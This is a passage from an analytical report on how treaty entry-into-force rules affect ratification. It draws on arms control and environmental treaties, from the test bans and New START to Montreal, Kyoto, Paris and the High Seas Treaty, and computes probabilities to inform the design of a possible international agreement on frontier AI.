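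The two treaties also required different sacrifices. Under the partial ban, the three powers could keep developing new weapons by testing underground, and their publics feared radioactive fallout. The comprehensive ban would have ended their tests altogether. Even if it had needed only the same three ratifications, it would have been harder to win support for.

The choice of rule is evidence of how much the negotiators trusted one another. In 1963 three governments had settled their main dispute and needed only one another's consent. In 1996 several governments feared that a rival would stay out of the treaty, so they demanded a stricter rule. That mistrust could have caused both the stricter rule and the missing ratifications, so the rule may not fully explain why the ratifications are missing.

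The dates of ratification give some support to the idea that refusals spread. Twenty-six of the listed states had ratified when the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Ten more ratified later, including Russia, and Indonesia was the last, in February 2012. Willing states usually ratify first, so ratifications would probably have slowed anyway. Russia's stated reason for withdrawing is more direct evidence that the American refusal mattered, although Russia withdrew 24 years later, during the war in Ukraine.

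The rule still mattered. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the ban would probably have been in force since the early 2000s among the states that accept it. International inspectors could then have visited suspicious sites in those countries, but not in China, Russia or the United States unless they had also joined. The two treaties therefore support the method of identifying the most reluctant states more than the method of multiplying 0.9 by itself 44 times.

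### What the comprehensive ban achieved anyway

Entry into force is only one of the three meanings of success. Between 1945 and 1996, governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, or about 40 a year. Since the comprehensive test ban opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them had signed it. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

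Tests became more frequent after the partial ban, rising from about 28 a year in the 18 years before its signature (499 tests) to about 44 a year in the ten years after it (436 tests). The ban moved the signatories' tests underground, and the amount of radioactive material in the atmosphere fell substantially. It therefore reduced the danger that most people were worried about, but it did much less to slow the arms race.

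The signatories of the comprehensive test ban also built most of its verification system without waiting for the missing ratifications. They set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the commission had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations and 14 of 16 laboratories by the end of 2025. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

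It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to the near-halt. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, well before there was a text to sign. Both had already carried out hundreds of tests and could learn a good deal from computer models, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would have. But France and China also stopped in 1996, and the monitoring network has made tests of any significant size much harder to hide.

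Very small tests are the exception. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the association's director, Daryl Kimball, on new American accusations that China and Russia have carried out very low-yield tests. Both countries deny it (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, though Kimball says the administration took no active steps to do so in 2026. On-site inspections might resolve such a dispute, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

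Kimball wants the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary measures in the meantime. For example, Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China could observe one another's *subcritical experiments*, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Observers would bring radiation detectors to confirm that nothing larger had happened. This would need the agreement of three governments instead of nine ratifications.

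Governments could also start monitoring frontier AI before a treaty enters into force, but they could not copy the test ban's network. A seismometer can pick up an explosion on another continent without anyone's permission. A large training run sends out no such signal, so monitors would need help from the companies and governments that host the data centres, any of which could refuse.

### Treaties that any group of states can bring into force

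The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996. The United States and Russia, which held by far the largest declared stockpiles, had not yet ratified it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was certain to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States and Russia. A country that stayed outside would have no seat on its governing council and would face restrictions on trade in some chemicals, so the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification. The Senate consented on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and Russia ratified that November. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared.

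Here the ratifications of less important states changed the choice facing the important ones. But the rule was not the only factor. The United States had decided in the 1980s to destroy most of its ageing stockpile, and it had agreed with the Soviet Union in 1990 that both would stop production. Membership also did not guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

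The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had a similar rule but a very different result. States adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, after negotiations in which no nuclear-armed state took part. It needed ratification by any 50 states. If each of the 122 supporters had an even chance of ratifying, independently of the others, at least 50 would ratify about 98 percent of the time. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

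The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no nuclear-armed member, so it does not oblige anyone to dismantle warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, and they point out that earlier bans on other weapons influenced some countries that never joined. That may happen over decades, but the treaty's entry into force is not evidence of such a change.

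| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from opening for signature to entry into force | States with the most to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 named states | 66 days | The three main powers joined, but China and France did not |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | 4 years and 3 months | The United States joined days before entry into force, and Russia six months after |
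| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have not ratified |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, 2017 | Any 50 states | 3 years and 4 months | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

An AI treaty that enters into force once any 50 states ratify it could either draw in the states with frontier developers or leave them outside, and the threshold alone would not determine which. The first fifty ratifications might prompt those states to join if they expected to lose something by staying out, such as access to chips or a say over the rules. Otherwise, the treaty could enter into force quickly without changing frontier training.

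### When every participant has a veto

India could hold up the test ban because the Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, which means every member must clear a proposal. The Conference has 65 members. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 52 percent of the time.

The real process is easier than that in one way, because a member that stays silent counts as agreeing. But it is also harder, because the Conference needs consensus on its programme of work each year. The Conference has not produced a treaty since the test ban. In 2009 its members agreed to start negotiations on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the negotiations from starting because it had less of this material than India and feared that a halt would make the gap permanent.

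The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. They had almost finished the text when, in July 2001, the United States rejected both the draft and the whole approach, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

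Other governments could in principle have finished the protocol among themselves, as Australia and its allies had done with the test ban, but they did not. Many thought an inspection system would be of little value without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, and this was part of the reason. Several also had doubts about the draft, but did not have to say so once the United States had rejected it. When one government refuses publicly, others can have objections they have not stated, so an analyst should not assume that persuading the one objector would be enough.

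Both American arguments would apply to an AI treaty. Inspectors may miss a dangerous model, and an inspection thorough enough to find one may also reveal how a company trained it.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement, and the convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last obvious chance to launch negotiations.

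Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the opening of the conference on 16 November in a dispute about the rights of observers. But many states supported a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one, and by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

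Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the following days:

| Time | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as a possible replacement for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
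| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and decide later whether it will be binding |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference accepted the last version. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia. News reports agree about the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened agreement to extend discussions for two years, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the rules that countries now propose could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

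A simple count of clearances would have predicted that the proposal would be blocked, since even a 1 percent chance of objection from each of 128 parties leaves only a 28 percent chance that nobody objects. The conference did agree, but only after the majority had rewritten the proposal until the most reluctant governments could accept it. Recording the result only as a success or a failure would leave out these concessions. It may be more accurate to predict that an AI agreement reached by consensus will pass but contain very little.

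Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the diplomats in Geneva could not have granted the clearance however long they talked, and the other delegations gave up their preferred wording to win a concession that nobody present had the power to make.

Supporters of a treaty can now move to a forum that decides by vote, as supporters of the test ban did in 1996, and they would probably get a text with prohibitions. But Russia and the United States, which are among the leading developers of these weapons, could still decline to join. The sponsors of Singapore's proposed framework convention on AI safety would face the same choice of forum before negotiations began.

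### New START and the clearances after ratification

Two-party treaties avoid most of these problems, but they still need domestic approval and must stay in force as long as the danger lasts. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

The US Senate took eight months to consent to New START. The vote was 71 to 26, six votes more than the required two-thirds. To win over sceptics, the Obama administration had promised to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the country's nuclear weapons complex. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in January 2011, and it entered into force that February, ten months after signature.

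For about nine years, New START worked much as intended. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged thousands of notifications about their forces. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, they extended it for five years. The treaty allowed one such extension, so the US Senate did not have to vote again.

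Russia then refused to let inspections resume and, in February 2023, suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer verify this through on-site inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

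New START received six main clearances: two from the governments that signed it, two from their legislatures and two for the extension. An estimate of its chance of entering into force would have counted only the first four. After that, its survival depended on whether both governments wanted to continue. If each had a 5 percent chance of pulling out in any year, independently of the other, the chance that both would still be taking part after twelve years would be only 29 percent. New START had lasted twelve years when Russia suspended it.

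An expiry date adds another decision and changes what happens if governments do nothing. A treaty of unlimited duration continues until someone withdraws, whereas New START ended because the two sides failed to agree on anything further. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, which would have added a third government with a much smaller arsenal and little reason to accept a cap. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that by September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday".

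The Trump administration has since been pushing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

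Of the three illustrative agreements, Design A looks most like New START. But Washington and Moscow had negotiated nuclear limits for four decades before signing that treaty. Washington and Beijing have never agreed to a binding limit on their nuclear arsenals, so there is no comparable record for estimating how they would treat a binding limit on AI.

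## Checking the estimate against environmental treaties

A limit on frontier AI would restrict companies as well as governments, so in that respect it is more like a pollution treaty than a treaty on warheads. Negotiators of environmental treaties have also tried several rules for entry into force, including some that weight each country by its share of the problem.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

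According to the United Nations treaty series, the protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption. The United States used about 30 percent of the world total, so without it almost every other large consumer would have had to join. Although the rule named no countries, it came close to giving the largest consumers a veto, while a small country's refusal made no difference.

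The US Senate consented to the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, six months after it was signed, which was much faster than usual for a multilateral treaty. Governments also had few companies to persuade and few factories to monitor, because a few chemical companies, mostly American and European, made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter.

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990) restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year of its entry into force, each member had to stop importing the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered from non-members. From 1993, any of these chemicals that a member exported to non-members counted against its own consumption limit. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, ban imports of those products from non-members.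 A non-member could escape these bans only if the members found that it was fully complying with the protocol. A refrigerator manufacturer in a country outside the protocol therefore stood to lose more customers with each country that joined.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each limit by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for the switch to substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover these costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Such help also seems to matter for other environmental treaties. In Spilker and Koubi's data, a country's odds of ratifying a treaty in a given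 year were about 70 percent higher if the treaty offered assistance to developing countries.

The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 limits were modest. Members had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. But they could tighten these limits through an *adjustment*, a decision that needs no new ratification and binds every member, normally six months after official notice. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to tighten a compute threshold.

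Members must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Under the original text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, which protected the largest consumers. The current version of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) instead requires it to include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for the delay and a majority of the other members. Members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out.

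Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, while an adjustment binds every member. A United Nations handbook on the protocol gives dates for examples of both. Members adopted the London Amendment in June 1990, and it entered into force in August 1992, more than two years later. They adopted the Copenhagen adjustments in November 1992, and these took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months later. Adjustments turned the 50 percent cut due in 1998 into a complete phase-out in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

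Every country eventually ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances are no longer used. The ozone layer recovers slowly because these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 2026 hole over Antarctica was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes to unusual weather. The hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels were still what they were in 2000. NOAA still expects the layer to recover later this century.

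### How much cheap substitutes explain

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded mainly because CFCs were cheap to replace. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. A government with figures like these would almost certainly have approved the protocol under nearly any rule for entry into force.

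But much of this was unclear to the companies in 1987. They had no substitutes ready for many uses, and several had fought the controls. DuPont had largely dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* says that some businesses that had lobbied against the protocol later developed lucrative substitutes. By the early 1990s they wanted tighter limits, because these would expand their market. The low cost of replacing CFCs was therefore partly due to the treaty.

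It is harder to tell how much the trade limits contributed. The same study examined 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 and sorted their trade provisions into 48 types, of which 28 restrict trade and 20 encourage it. Agreements with more restrictions gained more amendments and more new members. This is only a correlation, since negotiators may be more willing to include trade restrictions when they already expect broad support. The study also cites earlier work by Beron and colleagues, who dispute that trade limits made joining the Montreal Protocol more attractive.

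The Atlantic tuna fishery is a clearer example. The international commission that manages it restricts imports of tuna from ships registered in non-member countries. Owners of the penalised ships pressed their governments, and countries including Belize, Honduras and Panama reformed their fisheries and joined the commission.

Both explanations of Montreal's success are probably partly right. Large benefits made the biggest consumers willing to join, and the protocol's design helped to bring in the rest and let the limits tighten as substitutes improved. An AI treaty could copy the design more easily than the favourable economics. A CFC manufacturer could sell the substitute to the same customers, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell its customers.

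### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. On average, these countries had to cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. To take effect, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

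At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol. It could enter into force without countries responsible for up to 45 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States had the largest share, at 36.1 percent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, only another 8.9 percent could be missing. Russia's share was 17.4 percent, so Russia could then block the protocol alone.

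| Countries that refuse | Further share that can be missing | Countries that can now block alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | None |
| United States | 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 6.8% | Russia, Japan and Germany |

Germany and Japan ratified just before Australia announced its refusal in June 2002, which left the treaty dependent on Russia. By early 2004 about 120 countries had ratified, but the industrialised countries among them accounted for only 44.2 percent of the emissions.

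Russia had little to fear from the protocol. It had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third as the Soviet economy collapsed, so it expected to have spare allowances to sell. Judged only by its preferences, Russia should have approved easily, but its approval had become very valuable to the other governments. In late 2001 they nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

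An analyst who listed the necessary clearances in 1998 could reasonably have treated Russia as replaceable. When approval requires a minimum combined share, one country's refusal can turn another into a veto player, so the analyst has to revise the list after every refusal. A veto player that already favours the agreement may also delay its approval to get more in return.

The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol had less to do with the Senate's procedure than with the treaty itself. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. It had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0, under the same two-thirds rule that would have applied to Kyoto. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer later estimated that Kyoto would cost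 the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value damage that is decades away, and later research has often found that climate change does more harm. Even so, they differ enormously from the estimates for CFCs. The Senate's average approval rate would have been a very poor estimate for either treaty, because approval was almost certain for Montreal and almost impossible for Kyoto.

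Kyoto did not achieve much after it entered into force. The United States never ratified it, developing countries had no emissions limits, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. By 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher than in 1990.

That December the members agreed on an amendment setting a second round of limits, for 2013 to 2020. Three quarters of the members had to accept the amendment before it could take effect. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

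Spilker and Koubi classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two strict features, such as specific targets and enforcement. They found that the odds of a country ratifying a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower than for a soft one. But they classed both Kyoto and Montreal as hard, so strictness alone cannot explain why the Senate treated them so differently.

### What made Paris easier

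The Paris Agreement has almost the same rule for entering into force as Kyoto. It needed ratification by 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of emissions. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months later.

The agreement took effect quickly partly because the 55 percent threshold applied to the whole world's emissions, so no country's share was as large as the American share had been under Kyoto. China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18 percent, so even together they could not have blocked the agreement. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and enough others followed within five weeks to meet both conditions.

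The lighter obligations probably mattered more. Under Paris, each government chooses its own target. It must report its progress and submit a new target every five years, but has no legal duty to meet its targets. President Obama could therefore join by executive agreement, without a Senate vote, which would have been the hardest American clearance. In the last hours of the talks, the American delegation had insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a legal duty might have required the Senate's consent. The lighter obligations also made approval easier for other governments, since each could be sure that the agreement would not demand more than it had offered.

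The drawback of these concessions is that a president who can join without the Senate can also leave without it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026 after Trump returned to office.

The targets are also too weak for the agreement's purpose. Paris aims to keep warming well below 2°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out all their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies. Such projections were above 3°C when governments adopted the agreement. Paris may have caused some of the improvement, but solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper. Nobody can say exactly how much warming the world would have faced without the agreement.

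*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes the Paris Agreement as having broad membership but modest obligations. The Montreal Protocol also began with modest obligations, but its members could later vote to bind one another to stricter ones. Under Paris, each government decides at regular reviews how much more to offer. An AI agreement that let each government set its own training limit might, like Paris, enter into force within a year, but the governments with the most advanced developers could set limits that changed nothing.

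### The plastics talks and the consensus rule

In 2022, governments began work on a treaty to end plastic pollution, with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). They still have no treaty. Rounds in Busan and Geneva ended without agreement, and the talks have since gained a new chair (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026). Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

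The main dispute is about plastic production. Around 100 countries want the treaty to address it, and the European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December 2026. If both sides mean what they say, no text can satisfy everyone, so the winset is empty.

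The draft rules of procedure would allow a two-thirds vote when delegates cannot reach consensus. Saudi Arabia, India and several other countries objected to that rule in 2023, and delegates spent about two days of a five-day session arguing over it without settling the dispute. They have negotiated by consensus since then, so a few governments can hold up a text that most others want.

The need for consensus also affects what the text contains. The chair, Julio Cordano, has written an "aid to negotiations" with optional wording that would exclude either all plastic production or only the amount produced from the treaty. It also includes a statement that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano told the Associated Press that the talks had to produce a treaty "everybody can accept". Juan Carlos Monterrey, who has negotiated for Panama, fears that the paper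 "takes us further from a treaty". Delegates may still change or discard the wording. The text on autonomous weapons also moved towards what the most reluctant governments would tolerate.

Allowing a two-thirds vote might not be enough to adopt the production limits. About 180 countries have taken part in the talks, so the limits would need about 120 votes, and about 100 countries now want the treaty to address production. If the limits did pass, the countries that voted against them could still refuse to ratify the treaty. The consensus rule makes this serious disagreement harder to resolve, but did not cause it.

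### Any sixty ratifications for the high seas

The High Seas Treaty provides for protected areas and environmental impact assessments in the parts of the ocean outside any country's jurisdiction. Governments adopted the text by consensus in June 2023, after almost two decades of discussion and negotiation. It then needed ratification by any 60 countries to take effect.

The High Seas Treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and received its 60th ratification on 19 September 2025, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. After a 120-day wait, it entered into force on 17 January 2026. Design C also needs 60 clearances, and if each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting them all is 0.2 percent. But the High Seas Treaty could get its 60 ratifications from a pool of countries more than three times as large, so no single country could block it by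 refusing.

Ratification then sped up. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that the total reached 100 on 23 September 2026, after six countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, ratified in a single week. The first 60 ratifications had taken two years, and the next 40 took about one. The first conference meets in January 2027 to settle the treaty's institutions and operating rules, and only countries that have ratified can vote. South Africa signed in June 2025 but will very likely miss the chance to vote at the opening, according to *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (Walters, 2026). A deadline like this gives governments a reason to hurry, though some of the later ratifications may simply reflect slow domestic procedures that began years earlier.

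This rule could not have helped the plastics talks yet, because it applies only once there is a text to ratify. It also counts a landlocked country and a major fishing nation equally. The 60 ratifications did not by themselves protect any part of the ocean, because members still have to propose protected areas, agree on them and enforce the rules. The countries whose ships fish the most may resist.

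### Whether treaties in force achieve their aims

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a broad test of whether treaties work. They collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explains that the studies measured very different things, such as child labour and trade, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. They had published their plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, before doing the work. It included comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries, which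 makes it less likely that the researchers chose comparisons to fit the results.

Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments joined for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences when they broke its rules.

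Outside trade and finance, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only design choice with the potential to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from larger negotiating forums also seemed to achieve less, though the evidence is only suggestive. Negotiators may have weakened these treaties to satisfy more governments.

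Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow. Governments may instead be signing when they are already changing their behaviour. In either case, entry into force may be a poor measure of when a treaty begins to matter.

These findings have important limits. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a small effect in a large study can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Countries also choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may differ in ways that the studies could not fully correct for. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because too few rigorous studies exist. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which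 leaves no non-members for comparison, so the average for environmental treaties does not show that Montreal failed.

The success of trade treaties may not carry over to AI either. Spilker and Koubi point out that a country can respond to a trading partner's broken promise by withdrawing its own concessions, but it cannot sensibly punish a polluter by polluting more itself. If one country broke a limit on AI training, the others could resume training, but that would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. Restricting the offender's access to chips would be closer to a trade sanction.

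Enforcement can also make approval harder. If adding it reduced the odds of each clearance in Design B by 24 percent, as in Spilker and Koubi's comparison of hard and soft treaties, each chance would fall from 90 to about 87 percent. The chance of getting all 20 would fall from 12 to under 7 percent, so enforcement would be worth including only if it made the treaty nearly twice as effective. This is a rough illustration, because their figure describes yearly odds for environmental treaties and covers more than enforcement. Montreal's trade limits may have avoided the problem because they punished countries for staying out, giving them a reason to join.

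Even the Montreal Protocol still has problems with compliance and monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. The protocol also does not count chemicals that companies use up entirely as raw materials for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks from these uses, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

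At their November 2026 meeting, the members also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now covers, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade or on how to run new monitoring stations. These disputes came 39 years after governments signed the protocol, and long after its last ratification.

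## Choosing how many ratifications bring an agreement into force

Negotiators decide how many ratifications a treaty needs before anyone has ratified it. They can choose among four main kinds of rule:

- **All states.** McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give the example of a convention on the north-east Atlantic that needed all 13 of its parties.
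- **Any set number of states,** such as the 60 that brought the High Seas Treaty into force.
- **States with a set share of the regulated activity,** which the Montreal and Kyoto protocols combined with a minimum number of ratifications.
- **Named states,** alone or with a number of others. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 more.

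### Twenty states under each rule

Suppose 20 states negotiate an AI treaty, and each has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. To allow comparison with a rule based on computing capacity, suppose also that one state hosts 50 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, another 14 percent, and the other 18 host 2 percent each. These shares are invented.

| The treaty enters into force when | Chance | States that can block it alone |
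|---|---|---|
| All 20 ratify | 1.2% | All 20 |
| Any 15 ratify | 80% | None |
| 15 ratify, including three named states | 46% | The three named states |
| States with 60% of capacity ratify | 80% | The largest |
| States with 90% of capacity ratify | 55% | The two largest |

The chance that all 20 states ratify is 0.8²⁰. If any 15 ratifications are enough, the chance of reaching that threshold is the sum of the chances that exactly 15, exactly 16 and so on up to 20 states ratify. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 states out of 20, each with probability 0.8¹⁵ × 0.2⁵, so the chance that exactly 15 ratify is 17 percent. If three named states must be among the 15, all three must ratify (51 percent) and so must at least 12 of the other 17 (89 percent), which gives a 46 percent chance.

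The capacity rules give some states a veto even though no state is named. Without the largest state, the other 19 hold only 50 percent of capacity and cannot reach the 60 percent threshold. If the largest state joins, almost any combination of the others will supply the missing 10 percent, so the treaty is about as likely to enter into force as that state is to ratify. The 90 percent rule is equivalent to requiring 15 ratifications that include the two largest states, because the treaty needs both of them and can do without at most five small ones.

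Small changes in the number of ratifications required can greatly change the chance that an agreement enters into force. Requiring any 16 ratifications instead of any 15 lowers that chance from 80 to 63 percent, and requiring 18 lowers it to 21 percent. If negotiators under the 15-state rule made one government certain to ratify, the chance would rise only from 80 to 84 percent.

The large gap between the any-15 rule and the named-state rule is misleading. If every state's chance of ratifying stays at 80 percent, at least 15 states including the three important ones will ratify 46 percent of the time under either rule. The any-15 rule does better only because the treaty also takes effect in roughly another third of cases, when at least one of the three has not ratified. If the three include the United States and China, a limit on frontier AI may achieve little in those cases.

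If each state's probability of ratifying is fixed, naming a state whose ratification is required stops the treaty from taking effect without that state, but doesn't make the state more likely to join. The argument for naming states therefore depends on whether the rule changes their decisions.

### What a state gains by staying out

Under the any-15 rule, a state that stays out has a 67 percent chance of seeing the treaty take effect anyway, since that is the chance that at least 15 of the other 19 states ratify. It would then benefit from the limits on other countries' developers without limiting its own, which economists call *free riding*. Its own ratification would determine whether the treaty takes effect only 16 percent of the time, when exactly 14 others ratify. A government that wants the treaty may therefore still leave ratification to others.

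Under the all-states rule, no state can free ride, because the treaty doesn't take effect if any state stays out. Nor can a state that the treaty names as a required ratifier. A government that wants the treaty then has a much stronger reason to ratify, so its chance of doing so should be higher than 80 percent, and the 1.2 percent figure is probably too low.

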